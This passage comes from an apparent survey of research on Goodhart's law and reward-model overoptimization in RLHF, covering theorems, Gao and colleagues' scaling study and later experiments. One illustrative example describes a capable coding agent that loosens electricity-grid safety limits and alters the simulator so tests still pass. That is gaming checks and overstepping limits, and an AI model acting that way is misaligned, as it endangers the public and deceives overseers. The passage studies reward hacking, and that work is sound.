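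### Features that the proxy leaves out

Russell's argument about variables that an objective ignores provides a more concrete source of dependence. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell turned this argument into a theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In their model, the world has several attributes, and people want more of each. An AI maximizes a proxy that includes only some of them. Increasing any attribute uses up some of a limited resource, so only some combinations of attribute levels are possible.

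They illustrate it with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and true value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can't add up to more than 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy because those are easier to measure. Suppose the system starts with a score of 3 on each of these, which leaves room for 6.4 on each of the others, and that it always uses the whole resource:

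| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20.0 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16.0 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.1 |

True value rises at first because the system began with too little revenue and engagement. It peaks when all four attributes are equal and ends well below where it started. The decline gets steeper: raising the proxy from 10 to 12 lowers true value by 0.5, while the last increase, of only 0.14, lowers it by 1.9. The end of the curve looks like a sudden fall when true value is plotted against the proxy, even though the system is still making the same trade.

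The damage in the table is limited because diversity and well-being can't go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the AI settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum. Their main theorem shows that optimizing the proxy eventually pushes true value below any level you choose if an omitted attribute can fall far enough and gains elsewhere can't make up for unlimited losses in it. Formally, this second condition requires that the feasible states with at least a given true value form a closed and bounded set. It fails if attributes trade one for one and people value them equally, because the AI could then give up a million units of well-being for a million units of revenue without changing true value. Diminishing returns usually rule out such a trade.

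As with Russell's argument, whether the model fits a chatbot depends on how much the chatbot's good qualities trade off against each other. An answer can often become more polite without becoming less accurate, but the theorem's pessimistic conclusion depends on assuming that this is impossible once the resource has run out.

The theorem also assumes that the proxy never changes. In the same paper, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that people can do better by revising the proxy at regular intervals as the state of the world changes. This result is relevant to the persistence prediction, but Bostrom and Yudkowsky described designers who patch a goal after each failure and then leave the AI to maximize the new version. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's scheme, people keep revising the proxy, and the AI makes only limited progress between revisions.

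### The geometry of a peak

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) offers a geometric explanation of the same rise and fall. It studies decision problems with a finite number of states and actions, and describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. A reward function corresponds to a direction, and a policy's reward depends on how far its point lies in that direction.

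An optimizer that starts inside the solid can move straight in the proxy reward's direction. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's direction, the true reward rises too. Eventually the optimizer hits a face of the solid and has to slide along it, which still increases the proxy reward but may reduce the true reward.

Two dimensions are enough to see this. Let the proxy reward be y, the height of a point (x, y). The optimizer starts at (0, 0) and climbs straight to (0, 1), where it meets a wall that slopes to the left. It follows the wall to the highest possible point, at (−1, 2). If the true reward is y + 2x, it rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0. If the true reward is 2y + x, it rises from 0 to 2 and then to 3. The wall and the proxy are the same in both cases, but the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction is 63 degrees in the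 first case and 27 degrees in the second.

With many dimensions there are many walls, and the path can turn away from the true reward at each one. Karwowski and colleagues also proved that the proxy gain per unit of distance shrinks along the path, which helps to explain why a decline becomes more likely as optimization continues. True reward changes continuously along the path, although its slope can change abruptly at a wall. However, the path usually ends at a corner of the solid, and a slight change in the proxy's direction can move that endpoint to a distant corner.

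"Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" measured how often a decline happens in randomly generated grid worlds, trees and other small decision problems, pairing true rewards with proxies at various angles to them. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That percentage depends on how the problems were generated, so it isn't an estimate for language models.

The theorems show that the outcome depends on the structure of the error, which makes it harder to argue that severe decline is the default. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) makes that argument about general-purpose AI. It points out that training never produces exactly what developers intend, and considers the difference unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a mild outcome. The first point is hard to dispute, but not knowing the structure of the error is no evidence that it is the worst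 kind. The paper's claim that developers can't locate the breaking point in advance is better supported.

Karwowski and colleagues' remedy requires a developer to know that the proxy is within a certain angle of the true reward. The developer can then calculate when further optimization might start to do harm, and stop there. This prevented every decline in their experiments. It also gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because the rule stops as soon as any possible true reward within that angle would begin to fall.

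### At most one turning point

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, studied the shape of the curve for best-of-n sampling and similar methods. They use the same ranking of responses by proxy score as the earlier calculation of best-of-n's KL divergence, with u running from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. As n increases, best-of-n's choices move steadily toward the top. They concluded that expected true reward has at most one turning point as n grows, which leaves four possible shapes:

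| Khalaf and colleagues' name | True reward from bottom to top of the proxy ranking | Expected true reward as n increases |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Rises throughout | Rises throughout |
| Reward hacking | Rises, then falls near the top | Rises, then falls |
| Reward grokking | Falls, then rises near the top | Falls, then rises |
| Immediate decline | Falls throughout | Falls throughout |

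The theorem doesn't imply that a decline must occur, despite its title, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", because monotonic improvement is one of its four cases. It does limit how complicated the curve can be, which is useful to a developer looking for the best value of n, because a simple search will find the peak if there is only one.

The published theorem concludes that expected true reward changes direction at most once, but this does not hold for every bounded true reward, as the theorem claims. Suppose that true reward is 1 for responses between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the ranking and for the top 0.01%, and 0 for all others. Under best-of-n, expected true reward rises from 0.40 at n = 1 to 0.60 at n = 3, falls to less than 0.01 at n = 66, and then rises again, reaching 0.63 at n = 10,000. The conclusion does hold for best-of-n if true reward changes direction at most once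 from the bottom of the ranking to the top.

When true reward does satisfy the condition, the decline can be gentle. For example, a true reward of u − u^9 rises over the bottom three-quarters of the proxy ranking and falls to zero at the top. Its expected value under best-of-n is 8n / ((n + 1)(n + 9)), which is 0.40 at n = 1, peaks at 0.50 at n = 3, returns to 0.40 at n = 9 and falls to 0.07 at n = 100. As n grows, the expected value approaches the true reward of the response that the proxy ranks highest, so it ends below its starting point if that response is worse than the average one.

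Best-of-n also smooths over sudden drops in the true reward. Suppose that every response is worth 1 except the top 0.01% by proxy reward, which are worth nothing. Expected true reward is then the chance that none of the n samples comes from that top group, or 0.9999^n:

| n | d | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.90 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.37 |
| 100,000 | 3.24 | 0.00005 |

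No single extra sample makes much difference, but nearly all of the loss occurs between d = 2.4 and d = 3.2. A researcher who stopped at 100 samples would have measured a 1% loss and had little reason to expect a larger one with more samples.

### Catastrophe and capability

None of these models represents an AI's knowledge of the world, which is central to Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's predictions. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) presents a model built around that knowledge. In it, an agent knows its environment and chooses the policy that maximizes a fixed proxy. The proxy scores only outcomes, regardless of the actions that led to them, and its designer must choose it without knowing which environment the agent will face.

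They define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. The contemporary value is the best expected result from a policy chosen with no information about the environment or people's preferences. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, achieving nothing but doing little harm. The primordial value is the expected result when a highly capable agent maximizes a reward function that contains no information about what people want. They expect this to be much worse, since the agent would rearrange the world in pursuit of an arbitrary goal. A result is catastrophic if its expected true reward is below a threshold between the two baselines. Unlike catastrophic Goodhart, catastrophe in this sense leaves people worse off than if the agent had done nothing useful.

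Their main theorem gives the minimum amount of information about people's preferences that a proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe:

information ≥ (1/p) × D(V, W)

V is the catastrophe threshold and W is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. D(V, W) is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities V and W. The quantity p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. An outcome's attainability is the chance that a capable agent trying to bring it about would succeed, averaged over the environments the agent might face.

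If V is 0.5 and W is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is also one in a billion, the proxy must contain at least 4 billion bits of information about what people want. Each comparison between two responses supplies at most one bit, so the roughly 64,000 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues used could supply at most about 64,000 bits. Marklund and colleagues think the requirement for a realistic agent could be far higher, perhaps millions or billions of terabytes.

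The factor of 1/p is easiest to understand in a simplified case from their paper, where all outcomes are divided into L groups and only one group will turn out to be achievable. The agent knows which one and picks the outcome in it with the highest proxy score. The designer doesn't know, so the proxy's top choice has to be good in most of the groups, and the designer has to supply enough information for all of them. With a billion groups, this takes about a billion times as much information as with one.

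The weak point is the assumption that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that learning about one reveals nothing about the others. Reward models are useful because preferences generalize. Someone who dislikes an invented citation in one answer will dislike one in the next. Marklund and colleagues address this with a second theorem, in which outcomes fall into known clusters and the agent generalizes perfectly within each cluster. They argue that the factor of 1/p could remain enormous, but their argument relies on similar outcomes being achievable in the same environments, and the theorem still allows no generalization between clusters. The bound also counts information from any source. A language model learns a great deal about human preferences from its initial training on text, so the number of comparisons understates the information its designers have supplied.

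The result depends on capability because the agent must be able to find and reach the outcome that the proxy scores highest. Random or simple behavior is safe in this model, however bad the proxy is. In one example, a coding agent manages the software for an electricity grid, and its proxy counts outages and checks whether the code passes simulated tests. Most outages happen because equipment shuts down to prevent damage, so a capable agent reduces the count by loosening the safety limits, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes risk a catastrophic blackout. An incompetent agent would struggle to get any code change accepted.

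The theorem gives a much weaker bound for a chatbot answering a single fixed question. If the outcome is just the text of the answer, the model can produce any outcome, so attainability is 1 and the bound falls to the few bits given by D.

Marklund and colleagues also proved that limited optimization can help. They considered an agent with a KL penalty that keeps it close to the uninformed policies, much as RLHF keeps a policy close to the initial one. If some of those policies are better than others, even a proxy with very little information can raise the expected result above the contemporary value, provided the designer chooses the proxy well and keeps optimization weak enough. They call this Goldilocks' Law. Together with the main theorem, it implies that true value can start at the contemporary value, rise under weak optimization and end in catastrophe under unlimited optimization. The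 theorems don't determine the path between those points, so the decline could be gradual or sudden.

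## The 2022 scaling study with a reward model as judge

Theory doesn't predict the shape of the path from improvement to loss, so researchers have to measure it. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI made the first careful measurements, using a large reward model as the judge. They found that two short formulas described the gold reward (the judge's score) well. Many later researchers have copied their design.

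### How the experiment worked

The gold model was a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had trained for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following language model. The policies were versions of GPT-3, mostly with 1.2 billion parameters, which Gao and colleagues first fine-tuned on human-written answers. The policy generated pairs of answers to a broad range of instructions, and the gold model labeled 100,000 pairs. Gao and colleagues trained the proxies, which ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the other 10,000 as a test set.

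Gao and colleagues labeled the answer with the higher gold score as preferred in every pair, however small the difference. They had also tried assigning the labels with some randomness, but this made the results noisier. Human raters often disagree, so the proxies were trained on cleaner labels than human choices would provide.

Gao and colleagues optimized against each proxy with best-of-n sampling and with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy. They set the KL penalty to zero in all but one group of experiments. Afterwards, they shifted the scores so that the initial policy's average was 0 and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1. They also rescaled each proxy so that its confidence matched the gold model's on held-out comparisons.

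Drawing new answers for every value of n would have been wasteful, so they used a method that OpenAI's post on Goodhart's law also describes. Draw N answers to a prompt and rank them by proxy reward. If we pick n of them at random, the answer ranked i-th from the bottom is the best of the group when the other n − 1 all come from the i − 1 answers below it. The probability of this is

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

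where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With three answers and n = 2, the probabilities from worst to best are 0, 1/3 and 2/3. Averaging the gold scores with these weights gives the expected gold reward for that n, and the same answers serve for every n up to N. Neighboring points on a best-of-n curve therefore come from the same answers with slightly different weights, so some of the curve's smoothness is built into the method.

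### The two formulas

The gold reward R, measured from the initial policy's level, followed a different formula for each method:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β are positive and depend on the proxy, and each method has its own pair. In the best-of-n formula, α is the curve's initial slope, and β determines how quickly the curve bends downward. In the reinforcement learning formula, α is the gold reward at d = 1, where log d is zero.

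The second formula can't be right for very small d, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero. Gao and colleagues pointed this out and tried two alternatives. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) keeps the slope finite, but the resulting formula extrapolated much less well. The other alternative, d(α − βd^γ), has a third coefficient to fit, and the best fits had a small γ. It equals the best-of-n formula when γ = 1, and it approaches the reinforcement learning formula as γ shrinks toward zero, with α and β adjusted to compensate.

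### Where the gains peak and disappear

A curve peaks where its slope is zero. The slope of the best-of-n curve is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

d = α / 2β

and its height is α²/4β. (A caption in the study's appendix gives α/2β as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) The gold reward returns to zero, the initial policy's level, at d = α/β. This is twice the distance of the peak and four times its KL divergence.

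For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, which puts the peak at

d = exp(α/β − 1)

At the peak, the gain is β times d. It falls back to zero at d = exp(α/β), which is about 2.7 times the distance at the peak and 7.4 times the KL divergence there.

To see what this means in number of samples, we can use illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, which don't come from the study.

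| n | KL (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.00 | 4.00 | 0 |

Ten samples achieve 83% of the largest possible gain. A developer who uses 1,000 samples, about seven times the optimal number, loses only 5% of that gain. Losing all of it would take 24 million samples per prompt, so with these coefficients, overoptimization by best-of-n would mostly waste computation.

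Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further from its starting point than best-of-n can. OpenAI's post reported that in the settings studied, such as summarization, reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. If the peak is at 10 nats, then by the formula the true objective returns to its initial level at about 74 nats. Best-of-n would need e^75 samples to get that far, but a policy trained without a KL penalty can keep moving away from its starting point.

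### How well the formulas predicted new data

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran an experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well. This extended the range of d by only 30%, but most of the decline can occur in that added range. In the illustrative table, the gold reward is still within 5% of its peak at n = 1,000 but has lost a third by n = 60,000.

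The evidence for the reinforcement learning formula is weaker. According to the version of the study published in 2023, Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing all the data, then fitted its coefficients to the points at lower KL and checked the fit against the rest. This tests the coefficients but gives less support to the choice of formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the same formula fits training methods that have no separate reward model. However, a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, had a similar error. The results therefore support a smooth rise and fall more strongly than they support the logarithmic form.

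No formula worked well for the proxy reward. Under best-of-n, its curve looked almost straight but bent downward slightly, enough that a straight line fitted badly. The gold formulas fitted the proxy curves with a much smaller β, but they underestimated the proxy reward at high KL, where it seemed to grow roughly in proportion to d. Gao and colleagues could therefore predict the gold reward better than the gap between the proxy and gold rewards. The gold formulas are of limited use to a developer who has only a proxy, because finding α and β requires gold scores.

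All these curves are averages over many prompts, and the results for a single prompt can be far from smooth. The study's appendix shows which answers best-of-n chose for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", using the 1.2-billion-parameter policy and a proxy with 12 million parameters:

| n | Answer, in brief | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
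| 3 | A pipe that won't stay full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Best-of-10 selected the right answer, but best-of-30 selected a worse one with a higher proxy reward. Such jumps happen at different values of n for different prompts, so averaging over prompts hides them. A smooth curve shows that average answer quality declined gradually, but the answer to a single question could still go from good to bad in one step.

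### Larger proxies and more comparisons

With the policy and the number of comparisons held constant, larger proxies did better. Both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly and roughly linearly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. In reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every proxy and vary only β with size. This let them predict how high the gold reward would rise for a proxy of a given size.

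Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could withstand more optimization. The reinforcement learning formula is very sensitive to this coefficient. If α is 1, reducing β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 nats to 20 nats and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79. A modest improvement in the proxy can therefore allow much more training before quality begins to fall, although there is still a peak for any positive β.

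More comparisons also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues checked whether these proxies had simply trained for too few steps:

| Training data | Passes through the data | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons | 1 | 0.686 |
| 2,000 comparisons | 4 | 0.684 |
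| 8,000 comparisons | 1 | 0.655 |

Guessing at random gives a loss of 0.693. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times hardly helped, while training for the same number of steps on new comparisons helped considerably. Larger proxies didn't cross the threshold much earlier than smaller ones. This contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal findings, and Gao and colleagues thought it might be specific to their setup.

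They found no clean rule for how α and β depend on the number of comparisons. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) later proposed that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller.

### Larger policies and the KL penalty

Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, both trained against the 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold rewards was almost the same. Results were similar with a 3-billion-parameter proxy. The early writers expected stronger optimizers to do worse, and one might have expected the larger policy to find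 the proxy's errors sooner.

This is evidence against one version of the capability prediction, that optimizing a larger language model against the same proxy does more damage. But the experiment included only two sizes, and neither model had learned much about how its answers were scored. Gao and colleagues suggested that making the policy larger may only make it better at imitating the human-written answers it learned from before optimization. In that case, a larger policy would start with better answers without searching more thoroughly for the proxy's errors.

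At any given KL divergence, a policy trained with a KL penalty reached a higher proxy reward than one trained without it, but no higher gold reward. The penalty only made the policy settle at a lower KL, much as stopping training early would. If the developer sets it correctly, the penalty can keep a policy near its peak gold reward, but it can't raise that peak.

Gao and colleagues were less confident in this result than in the others. In online comments, they said they had seen the same behavior in other environments, but not with some other training settings. They guessed that a penalized policy takes many more steps to reach the same KL, and that something in the extra steps raises the proxy reward without improving the answers. One commenter argued that the result must not hold for a good enough proxy, because if the proxy were nearly identical to the gold model, a higher proxy reward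 at a given KL would also mean a higher gold reward.

Reinforcement learning and best-of-n look more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward instead of d, but they still differ. For the same increase in proxy reward, reinforcement learning at first produced a smaller increase in gold reward than best-of-n, but it later reached a higher peak in gold reward. This difference is another reason not to treat the two methods as the same process at different strengths.

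### What α and β might measure

Gao and colleagues tried to match the coefficients to the four types of Goodhart's law. They linked α to regressional Goodhart, which is selection for noise. Independent normal noise lowers the slope of the gold reward without bending the line, so they interpreted the difference between the proxy's slope and α as the amount of regressional Goodhart. They expected extremal Goodhart, in which the proxy fails on unfamiliar answers, to account for most of β.

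The first interpretation has a problem with units in the reinforcement learning formula. Measuring KL in bits instead of nats multiplies d by 1.2, which adds 0.18 to log d. To keep the curve the same, part of the β term has to move into α. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, α becomes 9% larger relative to the proxy's slope, but the amount of regressional Goodhart can't depend on the choice of units. The best-of-n formula doesn't have this problem, because a change of units rescales α and the proxy's slope by the same factor. However, the interpretation still requires the best-of-n proxy curve to be straight, and a straight line fitted it badly.

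Gao and colleagues also rescaled the proxies by adjusting each one's confidence, which shrinks the scores of a noisy proxy. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an article about agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes a similar correction. It describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest type to beat because a Bayesian can discount a noisy measurement. The slopes Gao and colleagues plotted may therefore understate how much selection for noise took place.

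If independent normal noise were the only error, a proxy's accuracy would also determine how inefficient optimization is. For a proxy that agrees with the gold model on a fraction a of random pairs, the gold reward would rise

sin²(π(a − 1/2))

times as fast as the unscaled proxy reward. This is 0.5 for an accuracy of 75% and 0.21 for an accuracy of 65%. Two equally accurate proxies would have the same gap. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, derived a relationship from the same assumptions and compared it with experiments. They trained ten reward models on data with different proportions of flipped labels and treated each in turn as the gold model. Proxies with similar accuracy differed considerably in how much they overoptimized. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that proxies with the same test loss hold up equally well, but Wen and colleagues'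 result suggests that a single measure of error isn't enough.

The argument about β starts from a firmer point. Since independent normal noise can't cause a decline, some other error must be present. One candidate is independent noise with a heavy tail, the subject of the post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*

The shape of the proxy curves makes this explanation unlikely. If the probability of a proxy reward above t fell as t^−2, the best proxy reward among n samples would grow roughly with the square root of n, increasing almost eightfold between n = 1,000 and n = 60,000. Even an exponential tail would make the curve bend upward when plotted against d. The measured best-of-n curves bent slightly downward, so the proxy rewards had light tails over the range Gao and colleagues sampled. Errors too rare to appear in 60,000 samples could still be distributed differently.

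The remaining possibility is that the proxy's errors depend on the answer's true value, as they would under extremal Goodhart. Gao and colleagues gave the example of a proxy that learns to favor long answers because the longer answers in its training data were better. Once optimization makes answers longer than any in that data, adding length no longer improves them. On this interpretation, a larger proxy has a smaller β because it scores unfamiliar answers more accurately.

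Causal Goodhart could also produce this curve. Gao and colleagues used answer length to illustrate causal Goodhart too, but expected it to behave like regressional Goodhart and leave the gold reward no worse. If padding makes answers worse, it would contribute to β. The curve alone doesn't show whether the damage comes from leaving the training data or from a feature that never caused quality.

A commenter doubted that the types of Goodhart could be separated so neatly. Gao and colleagues replied that one kind of regressional Goodhart can be separated, but that the rest is "a bit blurry". The published version of the study keeps the interpretation of α but omits the passage connecting β to extremal Goodhart.

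According to the same passage, the β term leads to an unbounded loss in the limit of optimization. Both formulas do go to minus infinity as d grows, but a policy with a maximum answer length can produce only a finite number of answers. Its gold reward therefore has a minimum, so both formulas must be wrong for large enough d. The fitted curves don't show how bad the worst answers are.

The β term also doesn't match the usual description of extremal Goodhart, which *Embedded Agency* says involves a sharp change in behavior, often with little or no warning. The term is smooth, and its effect at n = 60,000 was predictable from data up to n = 1,000. If β does measure extremal Goodhart, then the departure from familiar conditions was gradual in this experiment, at least on average.

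### Repeated rounds of training

Developers often collect new comparisons during training and use them to update the reward model. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate how much this helps. They assumed that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, so that k rounds of length d/k cover a total distance of d. Each round contributes

(d/k) × (α − β log(d/k))

and the total over k rounds is

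R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Repeating the process for k rounds adds βd log k to the gold reward. At a fixed d, two rounds add 0.69βd compared with one, and going from three rounds to four adds only 0.29βd. The gold reward still peaks, but the peak is k times as high and occurs at k times the value of d. In this model, repeated rounds postpone the decline, as the persistence prediction describes, and also raise the maximum gold reward.

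Gao and colleagues concluded that repeated rounds reduce the harm in the β term but don't affect the regressional Goodhart in α. They didn't test this result, and they warned that it holds only up to some maximum number of rounds. The formula can't hold for a large number of rounds because R would grow without limit at a fixed d. Very short rounds cause this growth, since they fall in the region where the formula's slope is too steep. If we replace log d with log(1 + d), the total approaches αd as the number of rounds grows, which would mean that repeated rounds can at best cancel the β term.

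Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with much smaller models. Overoptimization decreased from round to round but didn't disappear, and for most methods the gains slowed after the third. Policies that started each round from the original fine-tuned model improved steadily, while those that continued from the previous round's policy often couldn't recover from earlier overoptimization. The formula can't account for this difference because it treats every round as a fresh start with the same coefficients.

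### The limits of a simulated judge

The gold model is itself a reward model, not a person. In the riddle, it scored the pothole higher than the sponge, so the wrong answer counted as the better one in this experiment. Gao and colleagues distinguished three ways a reward model can go wrong: it may be less accurate on unfamiliar answers, it may fail to capture the data it learned from, and that data may not reflect what people actually want. Their experiment measures the first two. They thought the third plausibly contains most of the difficulty of giving an AI system the right objective.

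The published version adds that the method gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, because reward models tend to be correlated with one another. If the proxy and the gold model share a mistake, the policy can exploit it and both scores will rise. Gao and colleagues expected the underestimate to get worse as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. The largest proxy was half the size of the gold model, so some of its apparent robustness may come from sharing the gold model's errors.

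All the reported curves also come from one set of instructions and one family of models, although Gao and colleagues saw similar-looking results with WebGPT. They mostly used default settings for PPO and acknowledged that other settings might produce different trends.

The experiment didn't involve adversarial Goodhart. Gao and colleagues didn't think their models were capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, but they considered it entirely plausible that future systems would be. They warned that the trends might then break down, perhaps through a sudden change in behavior, and advised caution in extrapolating from their results.

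## Later experiments on algorithms, data and safeguards

Gao and colleagues wrote that confirming their results in other settings would be extremely valuable. Other researchers have since changed the training algorithm, the amount of data, the proxy and the judge. Quality still usually rises and then falls, though the peak moves considerably and in a few experiments quality never rises. Several groups have also tried to prevent the fall, which tests the prediction that fixes only postpone it.

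### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, with no separate reward model. It relies on a property of the usual RLHF objective. If training with a KL penalty of strength β has found the best possible policy π for a reward r, then

r(y) = β log[π(y) / π₀(y)] + a constant for each prompt

DPO replaces the reward model's score in the Bradley-Terry loss with the right-hand side, then adjusts π until the resulting scores fit the raters' choices. The policy therefore serves as its own reward model. A smaller β lets the policy move further from the initial policy.

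In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, and tried seven values of β for each. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary to the one in the dataset. With all three methods, this win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved further from its starting point. The 2022 formula fitted these curves no better than a quadratic in d, but it had half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence.

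Many runs with a loose KL constraint performed best after a quarter of the training data and got worse over the rest of a single pass. Repeated examples can't explain this decline, because the policies had not yet seen any comparison twice.

Larger models overoptimized less. Under the same settings, the smallest model reached a much higher KL divergence and began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. In these methods a larger policy is also a larger reward model, so the benefit may come from the better proxy, and the result may not be evidence against the capability prediction.

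Length was only part of the problem. When Rafailov and colleagues added a correction that discourages long summaries, the win rate still rose and then fell. They traced another part of the problem to answers that the comparisons don't cover. Suppose one rater prefers answer A to answer B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has rated answer C. The DPO loss depends only on the relative probabilities of A and B. A policy that splits its probability equally between A and B fits the data perfectly, but so does one that almost always gives answer C. In a small artificial environment with a single comparison to learn from, all three methods shifted substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

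### How the peak depends on the number of comparisons

The rule that Aouad and colleagues proposed in September 2026 for the effect of more comparisons comes from a simple model. The model has a large collection of possible responses whose true rewards are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of them suitable. A policy that has M comparisons to learn from and a KL budget of K can then improve on the initial policy by at most

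gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The two terms inside the braces are separate limits, and the smaller one applies. The first arises because raising the average of a normal distribution by m requires a KL divergence of at least m²/2σ² nats from the original distribution. A policy that diverges by K nats can therefore gain at most σ√(2K). This limit would apply even if the policy were optimized against the true rewards.

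The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit any given prompt. The comparisons contain no information about other responses, so choosing one gains nothing on average. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of about 2pM responses, and the expected maximum of that many normal variables is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

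The limits meet when K equals log(1 + 2pM). With an illustrative p of 1%, this gives:

| Comparisons (M) | KL where the limits meet (nats) | Equivalent n in best-of-n | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 56 | 2.5σ |
| 10,000 | 5.3 | 550 | 3.3σ |
| 100,000 | 7.6 | 5,400 | 3.9σ |
| 1,000,000 | 9.9 | 54,000 | 4.5σ |

Collecting ten times as many comparisons justifies only about 2.3 more nats of optimization. For best-of-n, the useful number of samples therefore grows in proportion to the number of comparisons. Going from 100,000 comparisons to a million raises the largest possible gain by only 14%.

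Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget of about log(pM) and warn that a larger one risks overoptimization. Their theorem supports the budget better than the warning, because it caps the gain but doesn't imply that true reward falls once the policy reaches the cap. To prove that a policy can come close to the cap, they use a proxy equal to the average true reward of each response given the comparisons. With that proxy, expected true reward equals expected proxy reward, so there is no gap between them and no decline in true reward. The decline in real experiments must come from proxies that fall short of this ideal.

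Their experiments used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the judge and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. Even the largest proxy was much smaller than the judge, unlike in Gao and colleagues' experiment. A 4-billion-parameter policy wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the judge labeled 300 pairs per prompt. The researchers trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. For each proxy, they ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192 (a KL divergence of about 8 nats), and recorded the highest average gold reward.

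This peak grew roughly in line with √log M. Without label noise, the fitted curve a + b√log M explained between 97% and 99% of the variation in peak gain. For the smallest proxy it explained 99.2%, compared with 80.3% for a curve based on √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. Results were similar when best-of-n was replaced with a reweighting of the sampled responses that approximates reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. With noise that changed about a third of the labels, the √log M curve explained between 95% and 96% of the variation.

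There is strong evidence that growth is very slow, but weaker evidence that it follows √log M. For the smallest proxy, log M explained 99.0% of the variation when the labels had no noise, and fit slightly better than √log M when they did. The two curves are hard to tell apart over this range, because a curve in log M that matches √log M at 600 and 300,000 comparisons never differs from it by more than about 4% of the total rise. For the two larger proxies, √log M fit significantly better when the labels had no noise.

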